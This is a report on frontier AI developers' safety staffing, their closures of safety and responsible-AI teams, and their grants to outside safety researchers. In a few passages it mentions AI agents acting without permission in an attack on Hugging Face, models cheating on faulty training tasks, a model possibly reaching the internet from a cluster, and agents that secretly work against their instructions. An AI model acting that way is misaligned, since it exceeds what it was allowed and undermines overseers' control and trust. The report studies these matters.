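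The total number of staff is also uncertain. Epoch AI warns that staff totals for OpenAI and Anthropic come out sporadically, and that a total reported on one day may be months old. An old total could be far too low for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reported from Anthropic's share filing that the company's staff rose from about 940 to 5,300 in the 21 months to the end of September 2026. If Anthropic grew at a steady percentage rate, it had about 3,100 employees in mid-March 2026, and 119 safety staff would be just under 4%. It would have needed about 200 safety staff by the end of September to keep that share.

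*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), the successor to Google DeepMind's 2024 account, gives no headcount. In 2024 the AGI safety team did much of the company's frontier safety work itself. That work has since spread to "a huge number of teams across Google", so the team's size would now be a worse guide to the company's effort.

Glass.ai's count did not include Meta, which does not appear to have published a figure. The only separate figures for xAI and OpenAI come from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of Olson's column. It puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200, but it gives no source for either figure, so both deserve little weight.

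| Date | Source | Who counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Kokotajlo, in Goldman | OpenAI staff working on AGI safety | About 16 left of about 30 |
| August 2024 | *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind* | Google DeepMind's AGI alignment and frontier safety teams | 30 to 50 |
| March 2026 | Glass.ai, in Mint | Anyone at Anthropic found doing safety-related work | 119 |
| March 2026 | Glass.ai, in Mint | The same, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together | 373 of more than 11,000 |

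Glass.ai used a much wider definition of safety staff, which may explain most of the table's increase from a few dozen per company in 2024 to a hundred or more in 2026. The table is therefore not reliable evidence of growth. Hiring is easier to follow over time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could be used to calculate the share of openings for safety roles. Postings show whom a company wants to hire, though, not whom it employs.

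### Anthropic's 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began an effort across the company to strengthen its defences. The team thought Anthropic's exposure was growing faster than its protection, because its new Mythos model was a target for well-resourced attackers and its staff were using AI agents on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

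Whether these engineers were safety staff depends on the definition:

- **Alignment researchers only.** None of them count.
- **Anthropic's four areas.** Those who worked on security count. Reliability, which means keeping the service running, and privacy are not on the list. Anthropic did not say how it divided the 150, but an even split would make 50 of them safety staff.
- **Everyone whose work makes serious harm less likely.** Most of them might count, but so would a large part of any well-run engineering department.

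The security work was relevant to AI risk. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to its models' weights, the files a thief would need to run a model elsewhere. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which would hinder both human intruders and a model trying to reach the internet. But the company had strong commercial reasons to do both, and might well have done so without any concern for catastrophic risk.

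The date of the count matters as much as the definition. Counting all 150 seconded engineers in May would have more than doubled the 119 that Glass.ai found in March. By August most of them had presumably returned to products, so a count then would have shown almost no change. Some readers would have missed this, because ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* wrote that Anthropic "is seconding" the engineers, as if the move were just starting.

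Staff time is a better measure of a temporary move than headcount. If all 150 stayed for three months, they contributed about 37 person-years. It makes sense to credit Anthropic with that much extra security work, and with accepting delays to features, rather than with 150 more safety staff. The move also isn't a pledge, because the company reported it after most of it was over.

In the same passage, Anthropic also mentioned researchers who rotated from pretraining or reinforcement learning, the two main stages of training a model, to safeguards and security. These researchers fit the definition of safety staff much better, since they left capability research to work on safety. Anthropic did not say how many there were.

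### What a headcount leaves out

People outside the safety teams can do some of the most important safety work. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on many tasks and earns rewards for success. Anthropic has found that faulty tasks, especially ones a model can cheat on, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April 2026 it froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and asked the staff who had built them to test and fix them. It flagged problems in more than a tenth of the tasks. Hardly any definition of safety staff would include the people who made the repairs, and their work is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim that its safety work is spread across the company.

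Seniority also matters a lot. According to Mint, one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left the company in 2024, and a headcount counts his departure the same as a new graduate's.

Access to compute can vary even more. On the rough estimates above, OpenAI's Superalignment team received about $9,000 to $18,000 of compute a week for each of its roughly 25 members. Anthropic's safety work in July 2026 used around $140,000 of compute a week for each of the 119 people Glass.ai found. If Anthropic had three times as many safety staff, the figure would still be nearly $50,000. The comparison is crude because the two companies' figures cover different kinds of work, but two teams of the same size could clearly do very different research.

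The authority of safety staff is harder to measure than their number. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people at OpenAI who focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized", and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what researchers could publish. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" when he resigned in February 2026. Both accounts come from people who left, and they are more likely than most to be unhappy. Two months after Sharma resigned, Anthropic's security team was able to give its work priority over other work across the company, including research where necessary. A small team with that power may do more for safety than a large one that can only give advice.

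Counting staff now misses much of the work, because AI agents do it. Mint, citing the prospectus, reported that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If just 1% of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform were working on safety, that would be 300 agents, more than twice the number of safety staff Glass.ai counted at the company.

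However, an agent is not equivalent to a researcher, and writing 45 times as much code does not mean doing 45 times as much research. In *AI #194* (November 2026), thezvi mentioned a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If agents are weaker at safety research than at other work, a developer that replaces safety staff with them will lose more than its code output suggests.

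## The closing of safety and responsible-AI teams

Developers seldom publish headcounts, so most news about their safety staff comes from reports that a company has closed a team. The best-known example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ended in May 2024, but Meta, Twitter and Microsoft had closed teams doing related work before then, and OpenAI has broken up others since. Several of these teams worked on responsible AI, the usual corporate name for reducing the harm that current products do, such as treating some groups of people unfairly. Headlines often use "safety" both for this work and for preparing for much more powerful systems, which is a different job.

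None of these companies seems to have promised to keep its team, so a closure rarely breaks a pledge by itself. But a closure can make a pledge harder to check, as it did with Superalignment.

### What a closure can mean

A report that a company has "disbanded" a safety team can refer to any of four events:

- **Dismissal.** The company ends the jobs. Unless someone else takes over the work, it stops.
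- **Dispersal.** The staff keep their jobs but move into product or research teams, where they may not have time for their old work.
- **A leader's resignation.** The head of the team leaves, and the company either appoints a successor or breaks up the team.
- **Renaming or merger.** The staff get a new manager or team name, and much of the work may go on as before.

### Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

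Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which had around two dozen engineers and ethics researchers, in September 2022. A Meta vice president had praised the team only a year earlier, according to Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. Meta later said that most of the team's members were still at the company and worked directly with product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Also in 2022, Meta decentralised its separate Responsible AI unit to bring staff closer to product design groups. Both changes mainly dispersed staff, but Meta lost a group whose whole job was to look for problems across its products. An engineer on one product team will mostly see that team's problems.

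Two months later, Twitter closed its Machine Learning, Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team through layoffs. Elon Musk had just bought the company and was cutting about half of its roughly 7,500 staff to save money. Gizmodo (2022) found about half a dozen team members who said they had lost their jobs, and one of them wrote that Twitter had let go everyone on the team but one. The team audited Twitter's algorithms for unintended harm, and Twitter stopped using an automatic image-cropping tool after the team found evidence that it was racially biased. The layoffs also ended the team's research on which posts the algorithms amplified. The staff had expected this and rushed out months of research in the weeks before Musk took over, according to a Wired report cited by Bove.

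Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023 it eliminated the rest of the team as part of 10,000 job cuts.

John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, explained in a meeting that Platformer heard on tape that senior executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. The team had taught product designers to apply Microsoft's AI principles and had recently been looking for risks in the company's use of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes those principles.

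Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service, in the same month. The Financial Times reported that Google had also cut responsible-AI jobs, but Google called the claims inaccurate.

### OpenAI's teams since 2024

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which worked on whether the company was prepared for the technology it was building, after the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness and had worked there for more than six years. The company moved the team's work into other departments, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Shortly before the closure, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. One of his reasons for leaving was the limits on what he could publish.

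OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer first reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026) noted that it was unclear where the other staff had gone.

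Descriptions of OpenAI's mission alignment team differ, so it is hard to say what work stopped. Platformer wrote that OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quoted OpenAI's description of a team that worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The closure ended little technical research if Platformer's description is more accurate, but it dispersed a small alignment team if OpenAI's is. Either way, a team of seven people can't have done a large share of OpenAI's alignment research.

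The third case is the Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026, weeks after the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in existing teams each take one subject, such as biological risk or cybersecurity, but disagree about whether to call this a closure. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the reported reason was to streamline the company before it goes public.

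The change may also have happened before the report, since an OpenAI spokesperson had already told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams were sharing the preparedness work.

| Team | Date | Staff | What happened to them | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About 24 | Most moved to product teams | Direct work with product teams |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | At least six | All but one dismissed | Cost cuts |
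| Microsoft, ethics and society | October 2022 to March 2023 | About 30 in 2020 | Most moved, then the last seven or so lost their posts | Faster releases, then company-wide job cuts |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Unclear | Absorbed into other departments | Leader resigned |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | Seven | Moved to other teams | Routine reorganisation |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026, disputed | Unclear | Apparently all kept their jobs | Streamlining; OpenAI denies a closure |

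### Departures without a closure

Several of OpenAI's safety leaders left in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Achiam, the chief futurist; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The chief revenue officer and other commercial executives left in the same wave, so the departures were not limited to safety.

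When Heidecke left, OpenAI merged its safety teams into research. They now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job on an interim basis. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. A merger like this need not reduce safety staff or compute, but it makes one person responsible for both speed and caution, and outsiders can't see how she settles conflicts between them.

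Companies have also fired safety and ethics researchers without closing their teams. Google fired Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on its ethical AI team, in 2020, and several other leaders of the group then left. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees from its safety and alignment teams: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information.

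Balesni replied that he had never shared company secrets, and that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said OpenAI had complained about how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the attack, even though talking to METR was his job. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns but gave no details of the violations. Without those details, readers can't tell which account is right.

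Dismissing three people hardly changes headcount, but the three wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, the outside evaluators OpenAI says it still wants will learn less from its staff.

### The case for embedding safety in product teams

Companies that disperse a team usually argue that safety works better when it is part of everyone's job. Microsoft told Bove that it had spent years building responsible AI into its engineering processes, and Meta described its changes in similar terms. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, made a version of this argument in the memo announcing the 2026 merger, writing that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often, according to WIRED.

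The argument for putting safety specialists in product teams has some force. Product teams decide what to build and when to release it, so a specialist who works with them from the start can change a design before changes become expensive. A central team often sees the product late and can only advise. Microsoft's ethics team had this problem in 2022, when it wrote a memo on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team found that a prompt with an artist's name could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the concerns.

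But embedding also weakens the specialist's position. Part of the job is to tell colleagues to stop or slow down, which is harder when the specialist's manager is responsible for the launch. Some work, such as studying how to align systems that don't exist yet, doesn't belong to any product group, and the people doing it will probably drift towards the problems of the next release. Risks can also span several subjects. The Hugging Face attack involved both cybersecurity and AI agents acting without permission, so a company with separate owners for the two needs someone to combine their findings. Constantin's main criticism of OpenAI's new arrangement was that no single team "holds the whole picture".

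Later events can test the argument in any particular case. It gains support if the company:

- names the people responsible for the work the team used to do
- keeps spending at least as much on that work
- continues to publish the results

A company's claim that a closed team's work continues elsewhere is less credible if nobody can say who is responsible for that work, if the transferred staff end up doing ordinary product work, or if the company starts releasing products without the checks the team used to make.

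### Testing the argument at Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft does fairly well at naming the people responsible for this work and publishing accounts of it. Hutson and Crampton (2025), the head of its Trusted Technology Group and its chief responsible AI officer, presented the company's second annual account under their own names in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. According to the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Microsoft, 2025), the company reviewed every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service and every release of its own Phi models. These are the company's own claims, but they are specific enough for an insider to contradict.

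The evidence on resources is weaker. Microsoft reported that its "responsible AI community" grew from 350 to over 400 people in the second half of 2023, an increase of 16.6%, or about 58 people. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) added that the new members included existing employees and that more than half of the group worked on responsible AI full-time. If the same share of new members worked on it full-time, that would be about 30 or more people, at least roughly the size of the ethics and society team at its peak. But the existing employees who joined the "community" may be doing the same jobs as before.

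*Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) estimated that the group made up about 4% of Microsoft's AI staff. It assumed that the group was equivalent to about 300 full-time staff and divided this by Glass.ai's count of 7,133 AI employees at Microsoft in March 2023. The true share was likely lower, since Microsoft had probably hired more AI staff after that count.

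Another problem with treating Microsoft as a success for embedding is that most of the work it can point to is done centrally. The Office of Responsible AI sets the rules, and a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team advises on high-risk products, which is close to what the ethics and society team did. Microsoft also required all employees to take a course on responsible AI, and 99% had completed it by the end of 2023, but finishing a course is poor evidence that engineers design products differently. The record supports the claim that Microsoft kept a responsible-AI function after closing one team, but there is much less evidence about whether moving people into product teams worked.

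OpenAI did worse at publicly naming who was responsible for its Preparedness work. It moved the Preparedness team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other work in July 2024 without a public announcement. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, became an intern on a healthcare team in the spring of 2025, and the public learned of it from his LinkedIn page. By then OpenAI had put decisions about safety measures under a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff, chaired by Agarwal, but its published rules did not name the group's members. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, it was hard to know what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. Agarwal left in July 2026, and OpenAI then told Constantin that the leaders for each subject report to Jain.

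OpenAI does not appear to have published how much staff, money or compute it gave to preparedness before or after the change, so the effect on resources cannot be checked against published figures.

OpenAI's record of safety publications is mixed. In April 2025 it released a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it assesses catastrophic risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but pointed out that it dropped a promise to test versions of models that OpenAI had trained further to be good at dangerous tasks. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI also let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026, after the reported closure.

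The attack is weak evidence against embedding preparedness work in several teams, because a single central team might have missed it too. It happened more than a year after OpenAI said that several teams were sharing the work. David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, resigned in autumn 2026 and blamed something broader than team structure. He wrote that the company fixes problems only after they occur, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. If he is right, putting the team back together would not solve much.

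### Teams that companies created or enlarged

OpenAI has also created safety teams. In 2023, after its head of trust and safety stepped down, it stopped looking for a replacement and split the area among three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The change closed one team but was also a large expansion of safety work. However, Superalignment closed the following year, and OpenAI later put the safety organisation under a research lead.

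Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by more than a third in both 2023 and the first part of 2024, and Twitter's closure of its responsible-AI team may have encouraged growth elsewhere. Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat that her clients had responded to the closure by resolving to do better. She sells to those clients, so her account is only weak evidence.

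### Why closures get more coverage

Team closures are more visible to the public than team growth. A closure happens all at once and leaves people who are free to talk about it and often angry. Members of Twitter's team were posting about theirs within hours. Hiring is gradual, and the public usually learns about it months later from the company, which counts staff by its own categories. Microsoft's loss of about seven people in March 2023 became a widely repeated example of a company cutting AI ethics, while its gain of 50 or more later that year is much less familiar, partly because it is harder to interpret.

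Early reports of closures are also hard to correct. Constantin's article on the Preparedness team first ran without a comment from OpenAI, and she later said she should have asked for one. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), another AI-written entry in its incident monitor, is dated two days before OpenAI's denial. It presents the closure as fact and will be included in any count of the monitor's entries.

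Counts of OpenAI's closures also differ because reporters disagree about which teams to include. Panda called Mission Alignment the second core safety unit OpenAI had disbanded, a count that leaves out AGI Readiness. Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment, and CTech called it a predecessor of Preparedness, although OpenAI created Preparedness first.

A list of team closures misses gradual decline as well as gradual growth. Microsoft's bigger cut came in October 2022, when most of the team moved elsewhere, but it was the elimination of the last seven members' jobs that made the headlines. About half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, according to a former colleague's estimate reported by Goldman, and much of that loss would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A list of closures can also make a developer that never set up a safety team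 look better than one that set up several and closed some.

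## Developers' grants to outside safety researchers

Since late 2023, frontier developers have put money into three sizeable grant programmes for outside safety researchers: OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Fund, and the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs. The Alignment Project is the largest, with just over £27 million, or about $36 million. In July 2026, Anthropic's safety work seems to have used compute worth about that much every two weeks.

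### What outsiders lack

Safety researchers at universities and nonprofits often need money, compute and access to models. Money is the easiest to get from sources other than developers, since governments and foundations also pay salaries. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that independent researchers often have difficulty doing work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute.

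Developers sometimes give researchers free credits to use released models through an API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) thanks OpenAI for GPT-4o credits that enabled its experiments. Researchers with enough money could buy such credits instead, but they can't buy access to an unreleased model unless its developer agrees, so those who need one depend much more on the company's goodwill.

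Gifts of compute can also look more generous than they are. A cloud company that gives away £1 million of credits gives up £1 million only if it could have sold the same computing time to someone else.

### From announcement to payment

Announced money is what a funder says it will give, awarded money is what it has assigned to particular projects, and disbursed money is what recipients have received. These amounts can differ even at a well-run fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports AI safety work, recommended $6.29 million in grants between May 2023 and March 2024 and paid out $5.36 million, about 85%, according to its payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The three programmes that developers support do not appear to publish awarded and disbursed totals side by side.

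A grant's additionality depends on whether the company would have given the money anyway and whether the researcher would have done the work without it. UK AISI considers the second question in a smaller programme, the Challenge Fund. According to its *Grants*, applicants should propose research that would not otherwise happen.

Companies rarely have to show that a promise changed what they did. One of the promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 was to advance AI safety research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, including whether the company advanced such research. A company could earn that point with a programme it had started before making the promise. The researchers recommended that companies report, perhaps six months after a commitment,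 what they had done and whether it differed from what they would have done anyway.

### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

On 14 December 2023, five months after it pledged the 20% of compute, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, did not specify how much each would contribute. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs.

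Applications closed on 18 February 2024, according to an OpenAI post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue*, and OpenAI promised answers within four weeks. OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, according to the University of Virginia, where the computer scientist Yu Meng received $200,000 to study how to train models on imperfect human supervision. If OpenAI awarded the full $10 million, the average grant was also $200,000. Few grants can have been near the $2 million maximum, since a grant of that size would have taken a fifth of the budget.

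The programme continued after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team that May. Six months later, the University of Oxford announced an OpenAI grant to fund a doctoral student's work on the internal reasoning of language models (*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, 2024).

In July 2024, seven months after the programme's launch, one contributor to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* acknowledged support from an OpenAI Superalignment grant. This suggests that OpenAI was paying at least one recipient, but it is weak evidence of what the money achieved. The paper had many other funders, and its subject was not among the programme's listed priorities, which included interpretability and ways to supervise models more capable than people. The researchers might well have written it without OpenAI's money.

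OpenAI asked grantees for a short progress email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. If they all did, a reader could in principle trace all 50 grants through the papers that acknowledge the funding. Those papers would show what the researchers produced, but not how much OpenAI paid them or when.

Another OpenAI grant may belong to the same programme. *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* reported that Chien-Ju Ho, of Washington University in St. Louis, had received $133,000 to study when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. The university's article does not name the programme, but OpenAI had listed this topic first among its priorities.

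If the New Yorker's figures are right, OpenAI and Schmidt promised outsiders roughly as much as OpenAI gave its own Superalignment team in chips.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. On 25 October 2023 it announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropic funders, including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) described this as an initial funding commitment but did not list each funder's contribution. Even if the four companies had paid all of the first $10 million in equal shares, each would have contributed only $2.5 million.

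The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The fund made its first grants in 2024 to researchers it had approached, for work on new ways to test models' abilities and risks. For the next round, it asked in late 2024 for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

About a year later, in December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that eleven projects had received more than $5 million in total, an average of about $450,000 each. The fund chose them from more than 100 proposals. The recipients included Apollo Research, for tools to detect AI agents that secretly work against their instructions, and SecureBio, for tests of whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. "Received" suggests that the money had been paid out, not just awarded, though the Forum may have used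 the word loosely.

By the end of 2025 the fund had been running for over two years and still had money left. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research. Companies that wanted to help outside researchers could have moved faster, although the interruption when Meridian closed may explain some of the delay.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS). In its call for applications, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR listed up to £5 million of AWS cloud credits among the benefits for grantees.

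UK AISI selected projects in two stages. It first assessed short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. It then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full versions. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, over 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and their subjects include computer science, economics and learning theory.

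OpenAI joined in February 2026, when UK AISI announced the awards. It committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), with the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administering the grant. Microsoft and several other funders joined at the same time, bringing the total to more than £27 million.

OpenAI's contribution was about a fifth of the fund. The average project receives about £450,000, so OpenAI's money would cover about 12 of the 60 projects. OpenAI said its money would allow the fund to support more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This is plausible, because the deadline for applications had passed five months earlier. But UK AISI has not said how many projects it would have funded without OpenAI, or whether another donor would have filled the gap.

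The money reaches researchers slowly by design. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* provides for monthly payments in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, with an advance only in exceptional cases. If all the projects started in March 2026, last two years and spend evenly, grantees would have received about £7 million of the £27 million by the end of September, covering their work from March to August. Paying in arrears protects the funder if a project fails, but it is hard on a small nonprofit that has to pay salaries before the money arrives.

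A second round has not followed as planned. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised that it would open that summer. UK AISI's programme website, *The Alignment Project*, later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. OpenAI had promised money only for the current round, so the change doesn't break its pledge.

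| Programme | Money announced | Who runs it | Awards | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, including Schmidt's share | OpenAI | 50 | A recipient acknowledged support in July 2024 |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, including philanthropic money | Meridian, then the Frontier Model Forum | 11 in the latest round, plus earlier grants | The Forum wrote that the 11 had received over $5 million |
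| The Alignment Project | Over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | UK AISI | 60 | Rules provide for monthly payment in arrears |

Anthropic has supported two of the three programmes and Google one, but the funds' announcements do not include the amounts, so these contributions are harder to assess than OpenAI's. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, also makes its own grants.

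Fellowships are harder to classify than grants because a fellow may work inside the company. Glass.ai's count of safety staff, for example, included fellows. A developer could truthfully count the same person in both its headcount and its support for new researchers, so anyone adding up its contributions should check for double counting.

### How the grants compare with developers' budgets

OpenAI's $7.5 million was about 0.04% of the annualised revenue of over $20 billion that it reported for 2025. DIGIT, a technology news site, called even the full £27 million "a rounding error" next to spending on AI development.

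The grants look larger when compared with other funding for the field. OpenAI described the Alignment Project as one of the largest dedicated funding efforts for independent alignment research so far. University salaries are also much lower than those at AI companies, so the same sum pays for more people there.

The grants are better judged against how much more money the field could use than against the developers' revenue. OpenAI's acceptance rate of under 2% suggests a lot of unmet demand, but many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, because OpenAI had invited people with no experience of alignment to apply. The Alignment Project offers better evidence, because it shortlisted 41 proposals that it did not fund. At the average grant, funding them all would have cost about £18 million, or less than half a day of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Reviewers presumably found serious flaws in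 some of the 41 full applications, but a company that wanted to fund more outside research could have started with that list.

Developers could also help outside researchers by giving them access to unreleased models. Nvidia has promised UK safety researchers $250 million worth of computing, about seven times the Alignment Project's entire budget, but this would not give them access to any developer's unreleased models.

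### Whether the money buys influence

Critics of company funding worry that a developer will steer researchers towards the questions it likes, and that researchers will hesitate to criticise a company they hope will fund them again.

Steering is easy to see in OpenAI's 2023 programme, whose priorities closely matched the Superalignment team's own plan. The first priority was weak-to-strong generalisation, the subject of the team's December 2023 paper on weaker models controlling stronger ones. OpenAI had good reasons to choose problems it had thought hard about, and grantees could propose others. But when it joined the Alignment Project in 2026, OpenAI argued that outsiders are valuable partly because their ideas "may not align neatly with any one organization’s roadmap", which is a good argument against a company basing its grants on its own research plan.

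The AI Safety Fund had a narrower scope. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it would support only research on deployed versions of advanced models. Its grants could therefore fund tests of existing products but not studies of a developer's unreleased models, which may be the riskiest ones.

Self-censorship is much harder to detect, because it can happen without the developer asking for anything. A researcher whose experiments run on free credits knows that the company can decline to renew them without giving a reason. OpenAI's requirement to publish results helps a little, since it makes an unwelcome finding harder to withhold, but it doesn't protect the researcher's next grant.

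Meta, which has released many of its models openly, paid for travel and logistics for *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024). The researchers wrote that Meta had no editorial input, and there is no reason to doubt them. But the work began at a workshop that Meta organised, and the choice of subject and guests can shape a paper. A funder can therefore influence a paper even if it has no say over the text.

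The usual defence of these grants is that an outside body can choose the projects. The Alignment Project is a fairly good example. UK AISI set the research priorities, and OpenAI joined after the applications were in. Business Today repeated the company's assurance that its money would not influence the selection process. With this arrangement, a developer can't simply reject a proposal from a researcher it dislikes, as it could in its own programme.

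The separation is incomplete, however. Under UK AISI's guidance, each funder can review and score applications by its own criteria and set extra terms for commercial applicants. The published criteria also include how a proposal fits "industry or regulatory needs" for developing or deploying AI safely. A project meant to show that developers should not build a certain kind of system might score poorly on that criterion. One of the seven members of the advisory board works at Google DeepMind, though the others include academics and the head of Redwood Research.

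UK AISI also depends on developers, because it needs their cooperation to keep the priority access to leading models that it advertises as one of its strengths. This gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, although as a government body it would be hurt less by losing a grant than a university laboratory would.

An outside administrator may not last, either. In 2024, the AI Safety Fund described Meridian as its independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, took over the fund. The Forum now manages grants for research into the companies' models. It says it chose the latest projects through a rigorous review, but the fund no longer has the separation from the companies that its founders advertised.

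Having several funders may protect researchers better than any single rule. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* had support from the Flemish government, the European Union and the US National Science Foundation as well as credits from OpenAI, so losing the credits would not have ended its researchers' careers. Small nonprofits that test models are more vulnerable, particularly if they need a developer's permission to do their work.

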